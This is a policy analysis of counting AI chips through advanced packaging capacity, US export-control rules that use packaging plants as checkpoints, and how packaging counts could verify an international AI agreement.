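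Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its finding that the four companies used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity. Companies report revenue by division, so Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips from assumed prices. It also has to estimate yields and the number of packages per wafer, and companies do not disclose what their inventories contain.

A separate Epoch AI dataset covers the same companies by quarter and gives a somewhat different estimate of their share of CoWoS capacity, about 87 per cent for 2025. Their estimated share was 98 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of the year. Epoch AI uses a 10-week delay for logic in this dataset, because it counts a wafer when TSMC ships it, and assumes that about 70 per cent of Nvidia's unfinished chips have reached packaging.

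The quarterly figures weaken the case that packaging held back production throughout 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025 and memory as the main one after that. Packaging capacity was therefore a good guide to *W* for about half a year and a less reliable one afterwards.

### Packages per wafer

To estimate *N*, Epoch AI calculates the area covered by a chip's dies and HBM stacks, counting each stack as 11 by 11 millimetres. It then calculates how many interposers of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, excluding the rim. The same method gives rough values for two generations of Nvidia chip.

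The H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, has one logic die of nearly a full reticle, about 25.5 by 32.5 millimetres. It has room for six HBM stacks, but most versions ship with only five enabled, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. With three stacks along each long side, the die and memory cover about 47.5 by 33 millimetres. Small gaps and margins might bring the interposer to 50 by 35 millimetres. A wafer fits 28 interposers of that size in a regular grid, with a 3-millimetre rim left empty.

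Blackwell has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Its interposer is probably about 3.5 reticles, or 2,900 square millimetres, the size of TSMC's first CoWoS-L product. If the interposer is square, each side is about 54 millimetres, and 16 fit on a wafer.

Epoch AI gives yields of 95–99 per cent for CoWoS-S, which Hopper uses, and assumes that CoWoS-L yields are lower. The table shows how many good packages 10,000 wafers produce at different values of *N* and *Y*.

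| Packages per wafer | 90% yield | 95% yield | 98% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (slightly larger Blackwell) | 126,000 | 133,000 | 137,200 |
| 16 (Blackwell) | 144,000 | 152,000 | 156,800 |
| 28 (Hopper) | 252,000 | 266,000 | 274,400 |

The estimate depends less on yield than on the number of packages per wafer. Raising the assumed yield from 90 to 98 per cent increases the estimate by about 9 per cent. A small error in the interposer's size can change the estimate more, because only whole packages count. If Blackwell's interposer is 56 millimetres on each side instead of 54, only 14 fit on a wafer instead of 16, and the estimate falls by an eighth.

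The largest error comes from using an old value of *N* for a new chip. Applying the Hopper figure of 28 to Blackwell wafers would overstate output by 75 per cent. The mistake is easiest to make while a manufacturer is switching between generations. If half of the 10,000 wafers carry each chip, and both have a 95 per cent yield, the total is 209,000 chips. Each additional 1,000 wafers switched to Blackwell lowers the total by 11,400, or about 5 per cent.

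Old conversion factors will be even less useful for future packages. The 5.5-reticle interposer that TSMC has described would be about 68 millimetres on each side if it were square, and only nine would fit on a wafer. Larger packages also leave more waste around the edge of a round wafer. Twenty-eight Hopper interposers cover about 69 per cent of the wafer, while nine of the 5.5-reticle interposers would cover about 58 per cent. Dividing the old factor by the increase in area would therefore overestimate the number of packages per wafer.

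A wafer of Blackwells yields fewer packages than a wafer of H100s but more computing power. Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second. Epoch AI counts about 100,000 Blackwells at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. At a 95 per cent yield, 10,000 wafers of Blackwells would supply 380,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 266,000 for the same number of wafers of H100s. An agreement that limited wafers would therefore allow more computing power with each new generation of chip, and one that limited packages would allow an even larger increase.

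### Dividing the wafers among customers

Banks and research firms publish estimates of how many CoWoS wafers each chip designer uses. Epoch AI checks its own figures against several of these, including JP Morgan's.

| Customer | Year | Epoch AI (wafers) | JP Morgan (wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 377,000 | not given |
| AMD | 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 |
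| AMD | 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 |
| Google | 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 |
| Google | 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 |

The estimates for Nvidia and AMD are close. Those for Google differ more, perhaps because JP Morgan lists the wafers under Broadcom, which helps Google build its TPU accelerators and works on chips for other companies. Global Semi Research puts Google's 2025 use at about 80,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

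The agreement among these figures is encouraging but not conclusive, because they may not be independent. SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS demand nearly match Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI took some of its capacity estimates from SemiWiki. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot tell whether it relied on the same sources.

Nvidia's 2024 figures provide a rough test of the formula. At 28 packages per wafer and a 97 per cent yield, JP Morgan's figure of 192,000 wafers implies about 5.2 million Hopper chips. Epoch AI puts Hopper sales that year at about 2.7 million. Reuters reported analysts' estimates of about a million H20s, a cut-down Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China. Even if Epoch AI's figure excludes the H20s, the total is only about 3.7 million, so the formula's estimate is at least 40 per cent too high.

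Some of the missing 1.5 million chips can be explained. Nvidia had about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter ending in January 2025, which is roughly 300,000 chips at the prices Epoch AI uses. Those chips needed about 20,000 wafers, mostly in 2024. Nvidia also made H20s that it could not sell after the United States restricted them in April 2025. Based on Epoch AI's assumed production dates, TSMC packaged about 300,000 of these in 2024, using another 11,000 wafers.

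These two items account for a little over half of the gap. The rest could be because fewer than 28 packages fit on a wafer, JP Morgan counted wafers for other Nvidia products, or the sales estimates are too low. Public figures are not enough to determine which. An outsider with the wafer count but no sales figures would not have known there was a discrepancy.

### Counts from company revenue

The main alternative is to estimate chip output from financial figures. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using Nvidia executives' comments on earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated average price. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and divides that by an estimated price per chip.

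Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method when he said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hoppers and six million Blackwells outside China. His Blackwell figure counted logic dies, two to a package, so it equals three million packages. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, 7 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell packages, 15 per cent too low.

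Prices are the weak point of this method. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its four million Hoppers, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue attributed about $126 billion to Hopper, which would mean five million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. According to its changelog, Epoch AI also once found that its code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which had lowered its count of Nvidia's chips.

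In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90 per cent ranges is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Large data centres provide a reliable minimum for Trainium, but the central estimates rest on indirect evidence.

Packaging figures and revenue figures are wrong for different reasons, so it is useful to have both. Revenue leaves out unsold chips. Epoch AI estimates that the April 2025 restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000 unsold H20s, and Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s, an upgraded H100, in stock at the end of 2025. All of these chips had used packaging capacity, so a good count of packages would include them, while a count of sales would omit most of them until Nvidia found buyers.

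But the two methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI bases its estimates of wafer use on its revenue-based chip counts, so any error in prices carries over into the wafer estimates. Comparing those estimates with packaging supply can reveal a large error, such as a chip count that would have required more wafers than TSMC could process, but uncertainty about capacity would hide a smaller one.

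### Tracing chips to their owners

Counting AI chips doesn't show where they went, so Epoch AI has tried to work out which companies own them. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, use the results in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

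Epoch AI traced chips by dividing up estimated sales rather than by following individual chips. Nvidia says its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, using analysts' estimates and the companies' spending on equipment and buildings, then converts each company's share into a number of chips.

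The evidence is better for some owners than others. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, reported its chip count at the end of 2024 and its electrical capacity in each quarter of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that CoreWeave had about 497,000 chips in operation by the end of 2025. As a check, it calculated that a fleet of that size should have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing power belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

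Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit covers chips that appear in the sales estimates but have no known owner. It depends on the total of 20.2 million being right, and that total might omit chips that a plant made but never reported.

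Ownership also does not show location. Epoch AI does not record the country where a company's chips are installed, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI now also uses customs records to estimate where chips go. *AI chips*, a page that collects its research on the subject, reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself.

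### What outsiders would notice

Outside estimates work well for detecting large changes in production. In early November 2026, about five weeks after the third quarter ended, Epoch AI reported that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, roughly 65 per cent more than in the second, and that the total computing power of the chips shipped had doubled. If an agreement had frozen TPU production in the summer, a rise of that size would have been hard to miss.

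These estimates can also reveal large stockpiles. Epoch AI could not match about $2.65 billion worth of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024, or 36 per cent of the total, to any of the four big American designers. Chinese companies were reportedly buying as much as they could before American export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in December, worth perhaps $1.3–1.7 billion, which would explain half or more of the gap. Without such reports, a gap could equally come from idle capacity, customers that Epoch AI does not track, or mistakes in the model.

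There is a similar gap for packaging. In 2025, about 13 per cent of CoWoS capacity, or around 83,000 wafers, did not go to the four designers. That is enough for about 1.3 million accelerators the size of Blackwell. Much of this capacity surely went to other customers or stood idle, but an outsider could not rule out a secret order of several hundred thousand chips.

Smaller orders are even harder to detect. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwells needs about 6,600 wafers, or 1 per cent of the 2025 supply, while estimates of year-end capacity alone vary by 7 per cent in either direction. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Supplying a data centre of that size with Blackwells would take about 260 wafers, which TSMC's lines could process in less than three hours at their end-of-2025 rate.

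Packaging figures would not help detect chips that leave the plant legally and are smuggled later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. TSMC had packaged those chips in the ordinary way, so even a perfect count of its wafers would have included them without showing that any had been smuggled.

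## US export rules that use packaging plants as checkpoints

Packaging companies know how many dies went into each package, whether memory sits beside them, and how many packages left the plant, while outside analysts can only estimate these things. The US government already uses some of this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, has issued three rules since December 2024 that depend on what happens at or just after packaging. Under these rules, packagers vouch for the size of certain chips, memory exporters track HBM stacks sent to packaging plants, and sellers of older AI accelerators certify that exports to China do not use up capacity that American customers need. BIS wrote the rules to keep advanced computing power from China's military, so they produce only scattered figures on global AI chip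 production.

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send China chips above certain performance limits. BIS lists these chips under the code 3A090, where 3A090.a covers powerful data-centre chips and 3A090.c covers HBM. TSMC has to comply even though it makes its chips in Taiwan, because BIS claims authority over many foreign products that depend on American technology, software or tools. BIS is strictest with Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

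### Judging a chip by its finished package

A foundry often cannot tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. From October 2023, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. Customers could also lie. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, notes that a contract might forbid the foundry to examine the design file. Performance can be hard to assess even with the file.

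Packaging created another gap. A customer could order dies with 45 billion transistors each, collect them from the foundry, and hire an OSAT company to join two of them with HBM. Each die would be below the warning level, but the finished package would have 90 billion transistors. BIS described this kind of evasion. The risk was real, since dies that TSMC made for another customer had already reached the Chinese company Huawei.

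BIS responded by reversing the burden of proof, and companies have had to comply since 31 January 2025. When a foundry or OSAT company wants to export an advanced logic chip, or transfer it within a country, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A chip counts as advanced if the foundry used a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or built non-planar transistors. This covers far more than AI accelerators, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

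BIS treats approved and "authorised" chip designers as trustworthy. It has published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta and Microsoft. The "authorised" category is temporary. It covers companies headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, as long as they have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.

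A foundry that packages the chip itself must do so outside Macau and the D:5 countries and formally attest that the finished package is below a transistor limit. BIS reasoned that a foundry that does the packaging knows for certain what is in the package and does not have to trust its customer.

**An approved OSAT company packages the chip.** That company makes the same attestation.

If a customer wants to send dies to an unlisted packager, neither attestation is available, and the foundry must treat the dies as controlled AI chips unless BIS accepts the designer.

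### Counting transistors without opening the design

The attestation concerns the number of transistors in the whole package. BIS calculates this by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, then adding up the dies:

package count = (density × area of die 1) + (density × area of die 2) + …

If a process can fit 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre die counts as 25 billion transistors, below BIS's limit of 30 billion. A package with two of these dies counts as 50 billion, and a single die filling an 830-square-millimetre reticle counts as 83 billion. Because the formula uses the density the process allows, a customer can't lower the count by claiming its design leaves some of the silicon empty.

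The 30 billion limit applies to packages with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS's explanation of the rule gives no separate figure for 2028.

BIS chose these measures because companies can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packager. The packager can see how many dies it has placed and whether any HBM stacks are beside them. To attest falsely, the packager would have to misstate what its own machines handled, so its attestation is a stronger safeguard than a customer's claim about performance.

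However, BIS relies on vetting the packagers in advance and doesn't require an outside party to inspect the package. Its original list had 24 approved OSAT companies, including TSMC, Amkor, ASE, Intel, Samsung, GlobalFoundries and UMC. BIS looked for companies that were already working on advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and it reviewed them with other agencies using public and government information.

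A committee of several agencies reviews new applicants. It considers their compliance record, their ownership and business relationships, and whether officials should visit before approving them. BIS can suspend or revoke a listing. Companies from Macau and the D:5 countries cannot apply, because BIS believes they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

An approved packager therefore has something to lose by lying, but it also earns money from the customer whose chip it vouches for. BIS does not explain how it would detect a false attestation. It could examine company records or act on a tip, but the rule does not provide for routine inspections of packages.

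### What the quarterly reports leave out

The rule also requires foundries, but not packagers, to report to BIS every quarter on their sales to authorised designers of chips that are controlled or presumed to be. Each report gives the designers' names and contact details, the products and the quantities sold. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due by the end of May. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, and those few deal with many designers and packagers.

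The foundry also completes a form about each authorised designer, covering whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether it matches an entry on the government's screening lists, and whether anyone in the transaction appears to be overpaying. If the foundry answers "yes" to a warning question, it must investigate before selling the chips. The foundry relies on the designer for much of this information, although it can check names and ownership itself.

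These reports are the part of the rule most useful for estimating production because they include actual quantities. But they leave out approved designers, including Nvidia, Google (through its parent, Alphabet), AMD and Amazon, which together use most CoWoS capacity. BIS therefore gets figures for smaller and less familiar designers but not for the companies that sell most AI accelerators.

The packagers' attestations have a similar limitation. A packager doesn't need to state the transistor count of an Nvidia GPU, because the foundry can rely on Nvidia's own account of the chip's performance. Nvidia's main testing firm, King Yuan Electronics, was not on the original OSAT list, but that need not have affected Nvidia. The attestations matter mainly for other designers' chips, where they show that a package is too small to need a licence. BIS can't learn from them how many large chips are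 packaged.

BIS has said that it could impose additional reporting requirements on approved designers and OSAT companies that raise national security or foreign policy concerns. Using this power would be simpler than setting up a new system, but BIS meant it as a corrective measure for particular companies.

### Tracking memory through the packaging plant

*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) extended export controls to HBM. BIS argued that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and bandwidth, and that these systems could help with weapons development, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Controlling memory separately also makes it harder for a Chinese company with its own logic dies to turn them into accelerators.

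BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets out when an exporter can send HBM to a packaging plant without applying for a licence, even if the plant is in China. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or one of a group of close allies that includes South Korea, and must not have a parent company from Macau or a D:5 country.

The exception covers only memory stacks with a bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area, or about 400 gigabytes per second for a stack of 11 by 11 millimetres. Each HBM4 stack in a Rubin GPU supplies about 2,750 gigabytes per second, almost seven times as much. The finished package must also stay below the performance limits for controlled AI chips, apart from some work that a temporary licence permits. A Rubin package exceeds those limits too.

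The conditions are meant to keep memory from being diverted between the seller and the packaging line. For shipments to China and other D:5 countries, the company that designed the finished product must buy the HBM directly. In every case, the exporter must ship it straight to the packaging site. The exporter can't sell through distributors or use an intermediary, except a freight or customs agent hired by the packager. The license exception also doesn't cover packaging in any Chinese facility that makes advanced chips.

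The next step depends on who owns the packaging plant. If the packager is headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, such as Taiwan, it sends written confirmation that it packaged the HBM and shipped the products to the named designer. The packager keeps a record that BIS can request, and nobody else has to count the memory.

Any other packager must return the finished products to the exporter. The exporter, rather than the packager, checks that the number of HBM stacks in them matches the number it sent, keeps a record, and only then forwards the products to the buyer. This check is the closest any of the three rules comes to a material balance, which compares what enters a plant with what leaves it.

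A difference of more than 1 per cent is a "red flag", BIS's term for a warning sign that a company must investigate. The exporter can't forward the products, or send more HBM to that designer or packaging site, until it has resolved the red flag. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of noticing the difference. The report includes the quantities sent and returned, the names of the companies, the intended use and the steps taken to find an explanation.

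BIS therefore does not automatically learn of every discrepancy above 1 per cent. An exporter that accepts the packager's explanation has nothing to report. The exporter also has a commercial reason to accept it, because an unresolved red flag stops its sales to that customer.

Honest plants could exceed the limit quite often. Suppose an exporter sends 10,000 stacks to a plant that puts eight in each package. The plant makes 1,250 packages, and 2 per cent of them fail. If it scraps the 25 bad packages, 200 stacks will be missing from the returned goods, twice the number that raises a red flag. The exporter would have to decide whether to believe the plant's scrap records, and § 740.25 gives no standard for this. It also does not specify whether to compare shipments individually or in total over a longer period. If exporters only compared individual shipments, a plant could keep just under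 1 per cent of each one without raising a red flag, although the exporter would still see that the numbers did not match.

The exporter also has to know how many stacks are inside a finished package, where a lid usually covers them. The simplest method is to multiply the number of packages by the number of stacks in the design. A dishonest plant could falsify that count by replacing a stack with blank silicon. An electrical test would reveal the missing memory, but § 740.25 does not require one.

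### Conditions on H200 exports to China

In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews licence applications to sell some older AI accelerators to China. It had previously reviewed them with a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review if the exporter provides a set of certifications.

The easier policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is BIS's measure of computing speed, adjusted for the precision of the numbers a chip works with. BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so it doesn't cover chips that go straight to China after TSMC packages them in Taiwan.

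#### The capacity certificate

The exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply and that sales to China will not delay American customers' orders for any of its advanced chips. It must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for American users. BIS wants to prevent sales to China from reducing the supply of computing power in the United States.

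The certificate covers foundry capacity but not packaging capacity, and the two can be scarce at different times. If packaging is the bottleneck, 100,000 H200s could take up wafers that would otherwise hold newer chips. At 28 Hopper packages per wafer and a 95 per cent yield, those H200s need about 3,760 wafers. If the packaging lines could switch between the two chips, that many wafers could hold about 57,000 good Blackwells.

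The promise not to delay American orders would cover some of this loss, because it applies whatever the cause of the delay, but it covers only the exporter's own products. If Nvidia's exports took packaging capacity that AMD wanted, AMD's customers would have to rely on the foundry-capacity certificate, and it is unclear whether BIS would count packaging lines as foundry capacity.

H200s already in stock, such as those Nvidia held at the end of 2025, need no new capacity. An exporter selling them could therefore sign the certificate much more easily than one that had to restart production.

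BIS requires supporting data and says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. It doesn't require an independent audit of production schedules. To check the claim about diversion properly, officials would need to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order, which no record can show directly.

#### The 50 per cent limit

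The company's exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. BIS's introduction to the rule describes a limit on shipments, while the legal text counts total TPP, but the two measures give the same result for a single model with fixed specifications. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s for use in the United States by the time it applied, it could export up to 500,000.

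The total runs from the model's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application, so a popular chip starts with a large allowance. The total and the allowance stop growing as American buyers move on to newer models. The total excludes chips that an American cloud company installs abroad, because the rule covers only end use in the United States.

This limits where chips can go, not how many a plant can make. A company that doubled its American sales would double its allowance for China. The exporter must submit its American shipment figures as evidence. BIS could compare them with customers' records, but a packaging count would not help much, because the plant's operator does not know which packages will end up in American data centres.

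#### Testing by an outside laboratory

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the application. It checks their TPP, memory bandwidth, speed of connections to other chips, and amount of memory in the package. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, although it earns a fee for the work. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time.

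This is the strongest independent check in any of the three rules, because someone other than the manufacturer, packager or exporter handles the finished product. But the laboratory may test only a representative sample, which it chooses itself, and BIS sets no sample size. Suppose 100 chips in a batch of 10,000 were more powerful than the exporter claimed. A laboratory that tested 50 at random would have about a 60 per cent chance of missing all of them. Testing 300 would cut the chance to about 5 per cent.

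The laboratory establishes what kind of chip is in the shipment. It doesn't verify the 50 per cent limit, the capacity certificate, or the exporter's statements about the Chinese buyer, such as those about its physical security and its procedures for keeping out banned remote users. The exporter gets much of the information in those statements from the buyer.

### Industry's requests and objections

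BIS presented the foundry due diligence rule as its answer to chip companies that had asked for more guidance. Public comments, it said, had commonly requested more detail on how to confirm that a chip is below the performance limits. The rule gave companies a clear test but also set a presumption against them. BIS acknowledged that the presumption could catch a substantial number of low-risk transactions, but argued that designers from Taiwan and the allied countries supply the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most could continue without a licence as long as the foundry reported on them.

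Other commenters wanted BIS to name the Chinese plants that make advanced chips, so that exporters would have less to investigate. BIS said in December 2024 that it supported this, and it added companies to its Entity List of organisations subject to special licence requirements. But it refused to let exporters rely on the list alone. It was also still reviewing comments on rules it had issued in October 2023.

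The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, commented on both October 2023 rules and on the December 2024 rule that created the HBM exception. Two weeks after its comment on the December rule, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) addressed the foundry due diligence rule. BIS issued the H200 policy as a final rule without inviting comments, as US export-control law allows.

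Law firms that advise exporters have focused on the cost of compliance. Holland & Knight warned in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) of a significant new burden across the supply chain after BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026. It singled out Israeli designers, who can't qualify as authorised because Israel is outside the eligible groups of countries. It said any that BIS had not already approved would face immediate disruption.

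BIS's main argument for accepting such burdens is that customers have lied, and it reported persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries, shell companies and foreign subsidiaries. That is a good reason to doubt a customer's word, but a weaker reason to exclude a legitimate Israeli designer whose chip an approved packager could measure. However, a designer that might mislead a foundry could also mislead a packager about what its dies are for.

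### What is in force in December 2026

Several changes have altered the original rules, most recently on 19 November 2026.

| Provision | Current position |
|---|---|
| Presumption that advanced logic chips are controlled | In force since January 2025 |
| Attestations by foundries and approved OSAT companies | Narrowed in November 2026 |
| Authorised-designer status | Broadly available until 31 December 2026, then tied to an application |
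| HBM exception | BIS's online text dates from February 2025 |
| Case-by-case review of H200-class exports | In force since 15 January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion framework | BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and withdrew it in November 2026 |

The November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, is mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres. Packaging records would not reveal these rentals, but the rule also changes what packagers can vouch for. According to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026), the attestation routes are no longer available for designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, countries including China, others that BIS considers risky, and five newly controlled countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). These designers generally need to be approved or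 authorised.

Suppose a designer in Singapore orders a chip with 20 billion transistors, and Amkor packages it. Before November, Amkor's attestation would have been enough to overcome the presumption. Since then, the outcome has depended on the designer's own status, even though the contents of the package are the same. For the customers it distrusts most, BIS now relies mainly on vetting and less on packagers' evidence.

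Foundries and OSAT companies also need a licence to ship a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. This restores some of the foundry due diligence rule's original geographical reach. In January 2025, the rule's presumption worked with a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion framework, a Biden administration plan that divided countries into tiers. After BIS stopped enforcing that framework, the presumption appears to have had much less effect outside the countries where exports already needed a licence.

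The withdrawal did not end the older controls. After its May 2025 announcement, BIS told companies that they still needed licences for subsidiaries of companies from China and other D:5 countries, wherever those subsidiaries operated, according to Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says the November rule formalises the withdrawal. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the technical limits that define a controlled chip have not changed. The public can comment until 18 or 19 January 2027 (law firms give both dates), so BIS could still revise the rule.

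Authorised status for designers was due to become much narrower on 13 April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will be authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days from its application. A designer that applies on 31 December would keep its status until 29 June 2027.

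The change will probably reduce the information that BIS receives from foundries. Foundries don't have to report sales to a designer that BIS has approved, and after December designers will hold authorised status only while their applications for approval are pending. Each successful application will therefore remove another company's chips from the quarterly reports, unless BIS uses its power to ask approved designers for figures too.

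## Counting chips at a packaging plant under an agreement

BIS collects figures mainly about customers it has reason to doubt. An international agreement would need a count of every AI chip, including those of Nvidia and the other large designers. Governments that distrust one another would have to believe that count. Several groups have drafted such agreements or studied how to verify them, but most of their work concerns wafer fabs and data centres. Anyone designing a count for packaging plants has to borrow from older inspection systems, mainly the one for nuclear material.

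### What the drafts ask for

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers AI far more capable than humans a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors.

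Under Article VI of the draft, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of production so that inspectors track each new AI chip until it is installed in a declared facility. Tracking would begin with the fabrication of HBM and logic chips and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant where tracking was not feasible would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepted its monitoring arrangements. A packaging plant that kept inspectors out could therefore lose its AI business. The article also allows limits on annual production.

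Bracketed notes in the draft leave the monitoring methods and the exact definition of an AI chip production facility to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

Other proposals would count chips one step earlier, at the wafer fab. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argued that monitors at the production lines could determine the world's output of advanced AI chips fairly easily, because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer. Records would trace each chip through cutting and packaging to its final owner, and a shared directory would list the chip's identifier under that owner's name. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to verify that they stay within a production limit or make only authorised designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues,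 2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers record production volumes, specifications and sales.

Counting packages at the packaging plant shows how many accelerators are made from a fab's dies, which inspectors can't learn by counting the dies at the fab. But a count of packages at TSMC would miss logic dies sent to another packager, so inspectors need both counts.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which six include some form of production tracking and only three include inspections of chip plants. They expect tracking to be technically sufficient today because few companies make logic dies, HBM and packages, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites.

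Even with few plants to visit, inspectors might not notice a few thousand packages missing from one of them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the details of tracking to other work, and their analysis excludes legal and commercial obstacles.

Even small leaks matter. If inspectors account for all new chips, the search for hidden data centres only has to succeed once, when the agreement begins. But if inspectors later miss a package, somebody has to find that chip by other means.

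### Balancing parts against packages

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to nuclear material accountancy, the bookkeeping that inspectors use to check whether uranium or plutonium has gone missing. The central calculation is the material balance:

missing = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock the plant should have according to its records, and the closing stock is what people find when they count. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* distinguishes plants that process bulk material, such as powder or liquid, from sites that hold only countable items. Bulk plants expect a small discrepancy because measurements are imprecise, but at items-only sites the difference should be zero. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats any other result at an items-only facility as a serious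 problem, because someone has lost, diverted or misplaced an item, or the bookkeeping is inadequate.

A packaging plant handles dies, memory stacks and other parts that inspectors can count individually. Because the plant combines several kinds of part into one package, inspectors need a separate balance for each kind and a recipe that gives the number of each in a package. For a Rubin or Blackwell package, the recipe is two logic dies, eight HBM stacks and one interposer.

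The table shows an invented month at a plant that completes 100,000 such packages and rejects 2 per cent of them.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Interposers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 30,000 | 120,000 | 5,000 |
| Arrivals | 205,000 | 810,000 | 101,000 |
| Shipped in good packages | 196,000 | 784,000 | 98,000 |
| Scrapped in rejected packages | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| Damaged before bonding | 500 | 1,000 | 0 |
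| Stock that should remain | 34,500 | 129,000 | 6,000 |
| Stock that inspectors count | 34,500 | 121,000 | 6,000 |
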